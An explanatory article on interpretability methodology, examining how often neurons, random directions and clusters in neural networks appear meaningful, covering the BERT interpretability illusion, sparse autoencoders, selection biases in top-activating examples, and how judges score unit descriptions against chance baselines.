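# How often neurons, random directions and clusters look interpretable

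## Neurons, directions and clusters, and what it means for one to look interpretable

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody specifies what the numbers in between should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often by starting with one small part of the network, called a unit, and studying what makes it active.

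To inspect a unit, a researcher usually runs a dataset through the network, records how strongly the unit activates on each input, and tries to name what the ten or twenty inputs with the highest activations have in common. If they all show dog snouts, the researcher labels the unit "dog snouts", but if they are a jumble, it gets no label. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, describes this as perhaps the simplest way to study a neuron through a dataset. It is still a normal starting point. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining neurons in language models, characterises each neuron by the text segments that activate it most strongly.

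Language models now read much of the text used to interpret units. A typical example comes from Neuronpedia, a website with pages for a great many units in open models. Its page for one unit in the first layer of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B draws on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, used the unit's strongest activations to write its one-word label, "causal".

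### What the judgement claims

A label like that can imply at least three claims, which need different evidence. The weakest is that the top examples share a theme. It covers perhaps twenty places in two million tokens and depends on a reader seeing something common to them. Even this claim needs care, because picking only the strongest examples can create a pattern.

A stronger claim is that the unit responds only to the theme. Testing it means also looking at weak and middling activations, which are far more common than strong ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to Arabic script. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but when it is barely active, 25% are. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training text, so even 25% is a high concentration and the label is hardly wrong. But someone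 who read only the top twenty examples might assume that the weaker ones were just as consistently Arabic. Bricken and colleagues also distinguish specificity (when the unit is on, the theme is usually present) from sensitivity (when the theme is present, the unit is usually on). The Arabic unit is weaker on sensitivity. For example, it often doesn't activate on the prefix "al-", where a different unit does.

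Neither claim implies that the network uses the unit for its theme. To show that it does, one has to look at the unit's downstream effects. The standard method is ablation, which means switching the unit off and watching how the output changes. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image classifier that robustly and uniquely detects dogs. Without it, the network should get worse at classifying dogs. One can remove other neurons, which they call frivolous, without hurting the network's performance, whatever the neurons' top examples look like. A unit's label may also be a poor guide to its effects. The Neuronpedia page for the "causal" unit lists the words whose probability the unit lowers most through its direct path to the output, and "causal" is first.

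Conversely, a neuron whose top examples share no theme may matter a great deal to the output. Top examples are direct evidence only of a shared theme, so researchers who want to establish a unit's role collect several kinds of evidence. *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) on reverse-engineering image classifiers, gives seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. One is based on examples from the dataset, and another is that the later neurons drawing on the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), grades claims on six levels. The lowest is that information is present in the activations, and the highest is an account that predicts what the network would do in cases that weren't used to build the account.

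### Activation vectors, neurons, directions and centroids

For each input, a layer produces a list of $N$ numbers, its activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, which can be thought of as a point in $N$-dimensional space. A language model produces one such vector per token at each layer. A convolutional image network produces one at every position in the image, and researchers often average these into a single vector per image.

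A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector. A direction is any vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one in the same space, and its activation on an input is the dot product

$$f_{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x} = u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + \dots + u_Nx_N .$$

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron as the special case of a direction $\mathbf{u}$ that has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Anyone who can inspect a neuron can therefore inspect any direction, since both give every input a number to sort by.

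A direction can be chosen at random, with no reason to think it matters. To draw a direction uniformly, one samples $N$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and scales the result to length one. Another method samples from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. Activation vectors typically vary much more along some directions than others, and this method favours the directions in which they vary most. Directions drawn by the two methods may have different top examples and may not look equally meaningful.

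Clusters supply a further kind of unit. K-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into groups, begins with a chosen number $K$ of starting points. It assigns every activation vector to the nearest of them, moves each point to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The final means are the centroids. One can scale a centroid to length one and treat it as a direction, or one can rank the inputs by how close their activation vectors lie to it; Klindt and colleagues do both in different analyses. For a centroid $\mathbf{c}$,

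$$\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{c}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x},$$

so the two rankings agree if all the activation vectors have the same length. Otherwise they can differ, because the dot product favours long vectors.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Olah and colleagues discuss the standard example of a polysemantic unit, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When researchers generated images to excite the neuron, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property common to all of them.

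A neuron can look polysemantic simply because of the choice of axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a cat in the picture gives the activation vector (0.71, 0.71) while a car gives (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron is equally active for both, so it looks polysemantic. But the two vectors are at right angles, and the direction (0.71, 0.71) has activation 1 on the cat and 0 on the car, so the layer still represents them separately. Shi and colleagues use a similar rotation to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, and they define superposition by the feature directions instead.

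Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which developed the idea, discusses three stricter definitions without committing to any. A space of $N$ dimensions has room for only $N$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $N$. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if it can function with some overlap between them.

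Three features in a plane show how superposition can work. Suppose their directions are 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. If all three features are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, and later layers receive the same input as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works well only for sparse features, which are rarely active together.

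If networks do store features this way, single neurons are the wrong place to look, and one needs some method of finding the directions. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with the bias terms written out, it computes

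$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}\right).$$

The expression for $\mathbf{z}$ is the encoder. Each entry $z_j$ is the activation of one latent, and there are usually many more latents than coordinates in $\mathbf{x}$, often 16 to 64 times as many. The decoder multiplies each $z_j$ by its own column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$. The standard version adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input.

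A latent therefore comes with two directions: a row of the encoder, which governs when the latent is active, and a column of the decoder, which is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. To inspect a latent, one sorts the inputs by $z_j$ and reads those at the top, as before. The training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction. It does not require that a person be able to name the latents, or take into account what the network goes on to do with the activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that latents could in theory reflect only structure in the training data and be irrelevant to the network's function, so they test downstream effects separately.

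### Why a neuron might differ from any other direction

A neuron is just one direction among infinitely many, but it may be special because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result depends on the axes, so rotating a layer with a ReLU generally changes what it computes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for them, though many other writers use it for any coordinate.

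Klindt and colleagues give an argument for how this might favour meaningful neurons. With two neurons, the plane of possible activations before the ReLU has four quadrants. The ReLU leaves points in the all-positive quadrant unchanged, sends the all-negative quadrant to zero, and flattens each of the other two onto a single axis. Points in a flattened quadrant can then differ only in the activation of one neuron. They conjecture that neurons which are often active while the others are silent will be more interpretable. However, a privileged basis only makes features more likely to align with the axes, and superposition has the opposite effect.

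The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, offers no such incentive. It is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to through linear maps. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that if you transform the stream by any invertible matrix, and change every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, the model computes the same function with different coordinates. A normalisation step depends slightly on the axes, but removing that dependence did not change their results. On this argument, there is no more reason to expect a coordinate of the residual stream to have a meaning than to expect a random direction to have one.

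Trained models depart slightly from this. A few coordinates take extreme values, which would be spread over all the coordinates if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect the cause is the training algorithm Adam, which rescales its updates separately for each parameter. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single coordinates across pairs of language models and got an average correlation of 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation was higher before rotation in every pair they tried, so the effect is probably real, but it is small.

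A comparison between neurons and random directions means different things in different parts of the model. Just after a ReLU, it tests whether features have lined up with the axes. In the residual stream, neurons and random directions should look about equally interpretable, even if the model has many meaningful features.

### The base-rate question

Suppose a method has learned 100 units, and a rater who reads their top examples finds 60 of them meaningful. Judging that result requires a baseline, in which the same rater inspects 100 arbitrary units from the same layer, using the same dataset and number of examples. If 5 of the arbitrary units look meaningful, the method finds such units far more often than arbitrary choice does. If 55 do, the method has done little better than arbitrary choice, and with only 100 units on each side, a gap of five could easily be luck.

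The baseline rate is the share of arbitrary units that look meaningful. It differs from chance level, the score a judge would get by guessing, because a judge may well score above chance on an arbitrary direction's top examples.

A baseline of 55 would not prove that the 60 learned units are meaningless, because it could have several causes. The rater may see themes too readily. The dataset may be so repetitive that the top of any ranking looks coherent. Or the arbitrary units may be picking up real structure, because similar inputs tend to have similar activation vectors, and a direction that happens to point towards a group of them will rank that group near the top. Testing random directions in a trained network is not enough to tell these causes apart. It helps to repeat the inspection on a network with random weights, which processes the same data but has learned nothing from it.

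## How picking the strongest examples can create a pattern

The ten texts that score highest on a random direction can be similar even if the network doesn't use that direction. Similar texts tend to have similar activation vectors, so they score similarly, and most of the top ten come from whichever topic happens to score highest.

### A random direction through a thousand topics

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 contexts (short stretches of text) on each of 1,000 topics, and the activation vectors for each topic form a cluster. In a space with many dimensions, the cluster centres' activations along a random direction roughly follow a normal distribution. Let their standard deviation be 1, and let the contexts within a topic vary around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.3.

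The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.2 on average, and the second highest is about 2.9. Suppose the topic at 3.2 is cricket and the one at 2.9 is tax law. Contexts within a topic vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the highest of the 1,000 cricket contexts is about 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 1.0 above the cricket centre and the tenth highest is about 0.3 × 2.3 ≈ 0.7 above it. The tenth-strongest cricket context is therefore at about 3.2 + 0.7 = 3.9, roughly level with the strongest tax law context at 2.9 + 1.0 = 3.9. On average, between nine and ten of the top ten contexts are about cricket.

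A reader who saw only the ten contexts would label this direction "cricket", which fits all ten. But fewer than 4% of the roughly 28,000 contexts with an activation above 2 are about cricket, and some twenty other topics also have their centres above 2.

How coherent the top ten examples look depends on the gap between the two leading topics. This gap varies between random directions, and in roughly three out of ten it is less than 0.1. Even with a gap of 0.1, the leading topic gets about seven of the ten places. It would get three or four if contexts varied as much within a topic as the topics do among themselves. The calculation assumes that the layer puts similar texts close together, but it doesn't assume anything about the direction.

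It also predicts that the same direction can get an unrelated label on a different dataset. If the dataset has no examples about cricket, examples about tax law fill the top ten, and the reader labels the direction just as confidently.

### The BERT experiment of 2021

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, describes this effect in a real model. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final layer's output at the special token that opens every input. This activation vector is a list of 768 numbers, and they call each coordinate a neuron. As with the residual stream, there was little reason to expect these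 coordinates to look more meaningful than random directions.

For each unit, two annotators looked at the ten sentences with the highest activations in a dataset. As a control, they also looked at sets of ten sentences drawn at random. They recorded whether the sentences in each set had a property in common, such as a subject, a phrase or their length. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained top examples or random ones.

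| Ten sentences shown | Both saw a pattern | Annotators split | Neither saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron (25) | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top examples of a random direction (33) | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences (29) | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons, compared with 5.1 for the random sets of sentences in which annotators found a pattern. With so few units, either rate could easily be off by ten percentage points or more, but there is no sign that the neurons were special. Annotators found patterns much less often in random sets of sentences, so their eagerness to see patterns can't be the main reason the other rates were high. The rates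 varied greatly by dataset. Both annotators saw a pattern in three of six neurons and two of six random directions for the novels, and in 17 of 19 neurons and 25 of 27 random directions for the other three datasets combined.

The patterns did not carry over from one dataset to another. In the Quora dataset, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about what a particular song means. In the Wikipedia passages they were historical statements that opened with a date, and in the novels they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any one of these patterns would have made a convincing label for the neuron. Across the four datasets, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

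Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of English. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, given only its activation vector. The datasets therefore occupy different regions of the activation space, and different sentences lie furthest along a given direction in each.

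That doesn't explain why a pattern appears at all, which they attribute to local coherence, the same clustering that produced the cricket label. They distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes steadily more common along some direction, anywhere in the space. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset lies, and a local concept exists only as a cluster. If annotators are mostly noticing local concepts, the top sentences of a meaningful-looking unit should be about as close to one another as each is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The team measured the overlap between these two sets of distances. It averaged 0.026 for units that looked meaningful and 0.010 for those that didn't, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). Both values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test supports the explanation but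 doesn't show that it is complete.

The last cause is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per unit and another found 1.6.

The illusion also persisted when the team removed the 1% or 10% of sentences that lay farthest from the others. They checked this because such sentences rank near the top for many units. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places.

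BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. The team divided each neuron's activations into five levels and tracked how often common words appeared at each level. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the levels for roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. The trend held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would produce almost none. Looking at a neuron's top ten sentences is a poor way to find such trends, because sentences have many properties, and the ten may share some that the neuron doesn't track.

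The BERT result came from a small model, before researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models, and later writers have mostly described it in terms of superposition. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on a different interpretability illusion, attributes the result to subtle polysemanticity. On that reading, neuron 221 responds to several features, and each dataset happens to contain many examples of a different one. The original account differs slightly in that a local concept need not have its own direction, but under both accounts the neuron's label should change with the data.

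Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, took their prompts from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing. They also used output weights to find neurons that promote one particular next word. These weights provide evidence about a neuron's role that doesn't depend on its top examples.

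### The top is a small part of the range

Even on a broad dataset, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may be unlike the others that activate it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) illustrates this with an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds to visual static, images in which every pixel varies at random around mid-grey. If its activation rises with how probable an image is under that distribution, the optimal input is a plain grey square, because mid-grey is the most probable value for each pixel. But the static that typically activates the neuron looks nothing like that square. With 10,000 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, an image's distance from plain grey is nearly always between 98 and 102.

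The example applies most directly to methods that generate an ideal input from scratch. Searching a dataset is safer because it can return only real inputs. But the top ten examples still come from the extreme end of a distribution, and Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where in that distribution an example lies.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect occurs on the images that activate it most. They switched off each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a standard test set. They then added up the size of these changes over the neuron's most activating images.

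| Images included, by activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Someone who inspects 15 images therefore sees what produces only about 0.25% of the neuron's activity. A neuron can respond to quite different things at lower activations. Neuron 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Oikarinen and Weng also cite experiments, covered in the next section, in which people found neurons much harder to understand outside the very top of the activation range.

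Omitting the middle of the range can hide a bias that affects a model's performance. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model that had learned a known bias, which showed in examples of middling strength but not in the strongest ones. Retraining the model on examples found this way improved its performance on the groups the bias affected.

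The obvious remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations, which is now common. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the automated explainer up to ten of each latent's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of its nonzero activations.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing examples on more than 500 latents. Descriptions based only on top examples were short and specific. They were better at ruling out texts that didn't activate the latent, but they missed many texts that activated it weakly, and their overall accuracy was lower. Descriptions based on examples from every tenth of the activation range covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean much. The team points out that a test using only top examples would not reveal that descriptions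 based on top examples miss weakly activating texts.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests descriptions across the whole range of a latent's activations. A language model reads a latent's description and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of that range, and has to order the texts by how strongly they activate the latent. Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, it got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that account for the largest share of activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would give 17%. So most descriptions carry information about how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it does, but they are slightly worse for the most active latents.

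### Narrow datasets

The top examples for a unit can show only its responses to text that is in the dataset. A unit that responds to every kind of quotation may look like a unit for song titles if the dataset is a collection of questions about music and films. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, warns that dataset bias can produce misleading explanations even when all the examples are real texts. It adds that top examples show only what tends to accompany a high activation, not what causes it.

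Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A broad dataset helps but is not enough. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models describe and score latents from two language models, using text from the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code. On one common score, the ten best latents on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than two random selections would. Specialisation could explain why a latent scores well on ordinary prose and badly on code, but the Pile and C4 are both general collections. Drawing new examples from the same collection also reshuffled the rankings on most scores.

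Paulo and colleagues, however, found that using the text on which the sparse autoencoder had been trained made little difference to their scores. The two results are compatible because the average score over many latents can be stable while individual scores change a lot, as van der Ben and colleagues found. The samples van der Ben and colleagues used were also small, at 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens per collection, so a rare latent might have had only a handful of examples. The instability is probably less severe with more text, but a label based on one sample from one dataset still needs at least one replication.

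Dataset size also matters, because the best ten of a million candidates are more extreme than the best ten of a thousand. This makes it hard to compare units with different numbers of candidates, a problem that comes up again in a 2026 test of k-means clusters.

### Near-duplicate texts

Websites copy from one another, and many pages share standard wording, such as licence terms or cookie notices. Almost identical texts have almost identical activation vectors. If a press release appears on twelve sites and one copy is among the strongest examples, the other eleven probably are too. The top ten then look perfectly consistent but provide no more evidence than a single text. In the topic example, duplicates would form a cluster with hardly any spread, so they would be even more likely than the texts about cricket to fill all the places.

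Overlapping excerpts from one document have the same effect, and collections that are repetitive by design can too. Quora released its questions in pairs so that others could train systems to detect duplicates, and this may have contributed to the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in those questions.

To avoid this, a researcher can keep only the strongest excerpt from each document and discard any that share a long run of words with one already chosen. The researcher also needs to test a description on different texts from those used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing and testing, though that alone would not catch an article that appears in both sets under different titles.

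### Repeated single tokens

A language model begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token, so every occurrence of "the" starts out the same except for information about its position. Especially in early layers, the occurrences of one token can form a tight cluster, and dozens of them may rank together along a direction. A page of examples with the same word highlighted on every line looks orderly even if the unit does nothing interesting.

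The repetition can also mislead a reader into describing the pattern too broadly. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training language models to write better descriptions, discusses a latent that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A standard explainer described it as responding to third-person singular verbs. "Hates" is such a verb, but new texts written to match the description did not activate the latent.

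Writing new texts is a good general check, because the original examples can't show whether a latent responds when the theme appears in other words. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) applies this check to many latents and shows eight that had interpretability scores above 0.9 but did not respond to any of the new texts. For three of the eight, the problem may have been the texts, because they opened with the words that were supposed to activate the latent.

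A simpler precaution is to limit how many examples can peak on the same token, and to report how many did before applying the limit. Researchers can also look for contexts where the token appears but the unit doesn't activate. If a unit activates on "bank" only in passages about rivers, a description that gives just the word is incomplete. Paulo and colleagues note that such descriptions do well when a judge checks highlighted tokens, but less well when it must pick out whole passages that activate the unit.

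### Raters who expect a theme

People looking for a pattern often find one. In the BERT experiment, both annotators saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one annotator did in another 11, which makes 19 positive judgements out of 58. A single annotator would therefore have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets on average. Requiring both annotators to agree cut this to 14%.

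Ten texts have many properties, including subject, tone, length, grammar and punctuation, and the rater doesn't have to say beforehand which ones count. Three of the ten will therefore often share some property by chance. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach inkblot test, in which researchers may see confirmation of what they already believe. Language models can make a similar mistake when the prompt asks for a description without inviting the answer that there is no theme.

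Blind rating is the main defence. The rater should see top examples mixed with random sets and with the top examples of random directions, without knowing which is which, and should be allowed to answer "no pattern". The blinding in the BERT experiment was good but incomplete, because the annotators knew the dataset and were members of the research team. The rater can also write down the theme after reading half of the examples and count how many of the other half fit it, which prevents the rater from adjusting the theme to suit them.

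### Showcased units

Papers usually illustrate a method with a few units, and authors choose clear ones. If 1% of a layer's 10,000 units have striking top examples by luck, authors have 100 to choose from, more than enough for a paper. Leavitt and Morcos warn that this selection may be unintentional. Readers also have a hard time detecting it, since the examples shown are real.

The solution is to select units at random before looking at them and report the result for every one, including those that made no sense. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked their 25 neurons this way. A showcased unit can still show that something exists, and a detailed study of one unit may well establish what it does, but this doesn't show how many other units are like it.

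### The case for top examples

Strong activations can still be useful evidence. If a network uses superposition, they may show a sparse unit's meaning most clearly, because the weak ones consist largely of interference from other features.

Suppose a direction in a 768-dimensional space points exactly along one feature. The feature is present in one context out of 1,000, with strength 1. Each context also has 50 other active features of strength 1, in random directions. Each of these overlaps slightly with the unit, and together they add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50/768} \approx 0.26$. Half of the contexts with the feature have an activation above 1, but only about 0.0044% of the others do. The share of contexts above 1 that really contain the feature is therefore

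$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.000044} \approx 0.92 .$$

Above 0.5, the same calculation gives only 4%. The unit has a single, exact meaning by construction, yet a rater who sampled evenly from all contexts above 0.5 would see almost nothing but noise. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is designed to remove much of this noise, but some remains. The Arabic-script unit from the previous section behaved similarly.

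Strong activations also matter more individually. In the ResNet-50 results, the top 15 images make up 0.03% of the data but account for 0.26% of the effect, so each has almost nine times the effect of an average image. They are a reasonable starting point for a researcher who has time to look at only 15 examples.

But the random direction through a thousand topics produces much the same pattern. Cricket fills almost all of its top ten contexts, but makes up only about 40% of those above 3 and less than 4% of those above 2. We would expect a clear theme among the strongest examples and a mix of topics among the weaker ones from both a sparse unit with a real meaning and a direction with none.

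One way to tell a random direction from a sparse unit is to remove the contexts that fit the theme and look at the top examples that remain. Without cricket, the random direction's highest activation falls only from about 4.2 to 3.9, and tax law becomes the main theme of the top ten. Without the contexts that contain its feature, the sparse unit's highest activation falls from about 1.8 to 1.2, and the remaining examples have no theme. The difference will be less clear in real data, because texts on one topic share many features and the interference may also have themes. It is therefore best to compare the drop with the drop for random directions in the same layer.

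## How people and language models score a unit, and what guessing scores

To compare many units, researchers need a numerical score for how well each unit's examples share a theme. Some procedures show a judge, either a person or a language model, only the examples. Others give the judge a written description of the unit and measure how well the judge can use it to predict where the unit is active.

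| Procedure | What the judge sees | What the judge does | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rating | Top examples | Says whether they share a theme | Share of units with a theme | Not fixed |
| Two-image choice | Example images, then two new ones | Picks the new image that activates the unit more | Share correct | 50% |
| Intruder detection | Four active texts and one inactive one | Picks the inactive one | Share correct | 20% |
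| Simulation | A description and a text | Predicts the activation on each token | Correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Detection | A description and several texts | Says which texts are active | Accuracy or AUC | Depends on the mix for accuracy, 0.5 for AUC |
| Fuzzing | A description and texts with marked tokens | Says whether the marks are right | Accuracy or AUC | As for detection |

A text is active if the unit activates anywhere in it. AUC is the probability that the judge ranks a random active text above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half.

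### Asking people

The annotators in the BERT experiment used free rating. Its chance level varies with the rater, so that experiment included random sets of sentences. In a related method, raters judge how well a description fits a text. Paulo and colleagues gave people four possible answers, from "not related" to a description of what activates the marked tokens.

Forced-choice tasks have a right answer, so we know how often guessing would be correct. In the two-image task, a person studies images that activate a unit strongly, often alongside some that don't, and then picks which of two new images activates it more. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues used this task in the experiments mentioned in the previous section, where people did much worse outside the top of the activation range. Klindt and colleagues use no judge and instead compute how similar a unit's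 top images are to one another.

Intruder detection comes from research on topic models, which sort words into themes. A person sees several words from one theme plus one that doesn't belong, and has to find the odd one out.

Raw percentages from these tasks are not comparable. Suppose a judge knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest. If guessing scores $c$, the expected score is

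$$s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

A score of 64% at finding one intruder among five texts gives $k$ = 0.55. A judge who knew the answer equally often would score about 78% in the two-image task.

The number of trials per unit also matters, because guesses can score well above chance when there are few trials. With ten trials per unit and five options per trial, about 12% of meaningless units would score at least 40% from guessing alone, twice the chance level.

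### Scoring a written description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 to score descriptions of neurons in GPT-2. A language model reads the description and predicts how active the unit is on each token of some new texts. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$ and $s_i$ the predicted one, the score over $n$ tokens is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(s_i-\mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s},$$

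where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. It is 1 if predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The judge's choice of scale doesn't matter.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring one latent on 100 texts takes about 105,000 input tokens with simulation and 17,000 with detection. Because simulation takes so many tokens, researchers tend to use few texts, usually a mix of random texts and texts that activate the unit most, and the mix strongly affects the correlation.

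For example, suppose a unit is active in one text out of 1,000, and its description fits 90% of the active texts and 1% of the inactive ones. If we treat both activation and fit as yes or no, their correlation is 0.89 on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts. Over the whole dataset it is 0.27, because only 8% of the texts that fit the description are active. A correlation from a mixed sample is therefore a poor guide to the correlation over all inputs.

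In detection, the judge classifies whole texts as active or inactive. Paulo and colleagues use 100 active and 100 inactive texts per latent and show the judge five at a time. Ten of the active texts come from each tenth of the activation range. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether all the marked tokens fit the description. The marks are correct in some texts and on the wrong tokens in others.

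The same description can do well on one test and badly on another. One latent's description was about verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the latent was active on verbs such as "is". It scored only 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because it gave no way to tell which sentences with such verbs activate the latent. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could distinguish a marked web address from other marked text, but couldn't identify which part of the address activated the latent.

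Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that take less compute. Embedding scoring uses a small text-embedding model to measure how close a description is to each text. Surprisal scoring measures how much the description helps a language model predict the text. They report both as an AUC, so guessing scores 0.5.

All of these scores are based on the inputs that activate a unit. Intervention scoring instead changes the unit's activation while the model generates text, and measures whether the resulting text makes the description more probable. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores, so some latents that look meaningless from their inputs may have a simple effect on the output.

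### When "no" is a good guess

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the test texts are active and a judge who knows nothing answers "yes" with probability $q$. The expected accuracy is

$$A = \pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q).$$

With 50 active and 50 inactive texts, guessing "yes" with probability $q$ scores 0.5 on average for any $q$. With 4 active texts out of 14, a coin flip still averages 0.5, but answering "yes" to four of the 14 texts at random averages 0.59, and always answering "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71.

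*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, uses this mix of 4 and 10. For each latent, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads a description and 14 shuffled texts. Ten are random, two have the highest activations, and two are sampled so that texts with higher activations are more likely to be picked. The score is plain accuracy, so a judge who always answers "no" scores 0.71, provided the latent is inactive in all ten random texts.

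A score of 0.80 on this test is therefore only 30% of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score, while 0.80 on a balanced test is 60% of the way from 0.5. A description that fits only the two strongest texts scores 12/14, or 0.86, even though it misses half of the active ones.

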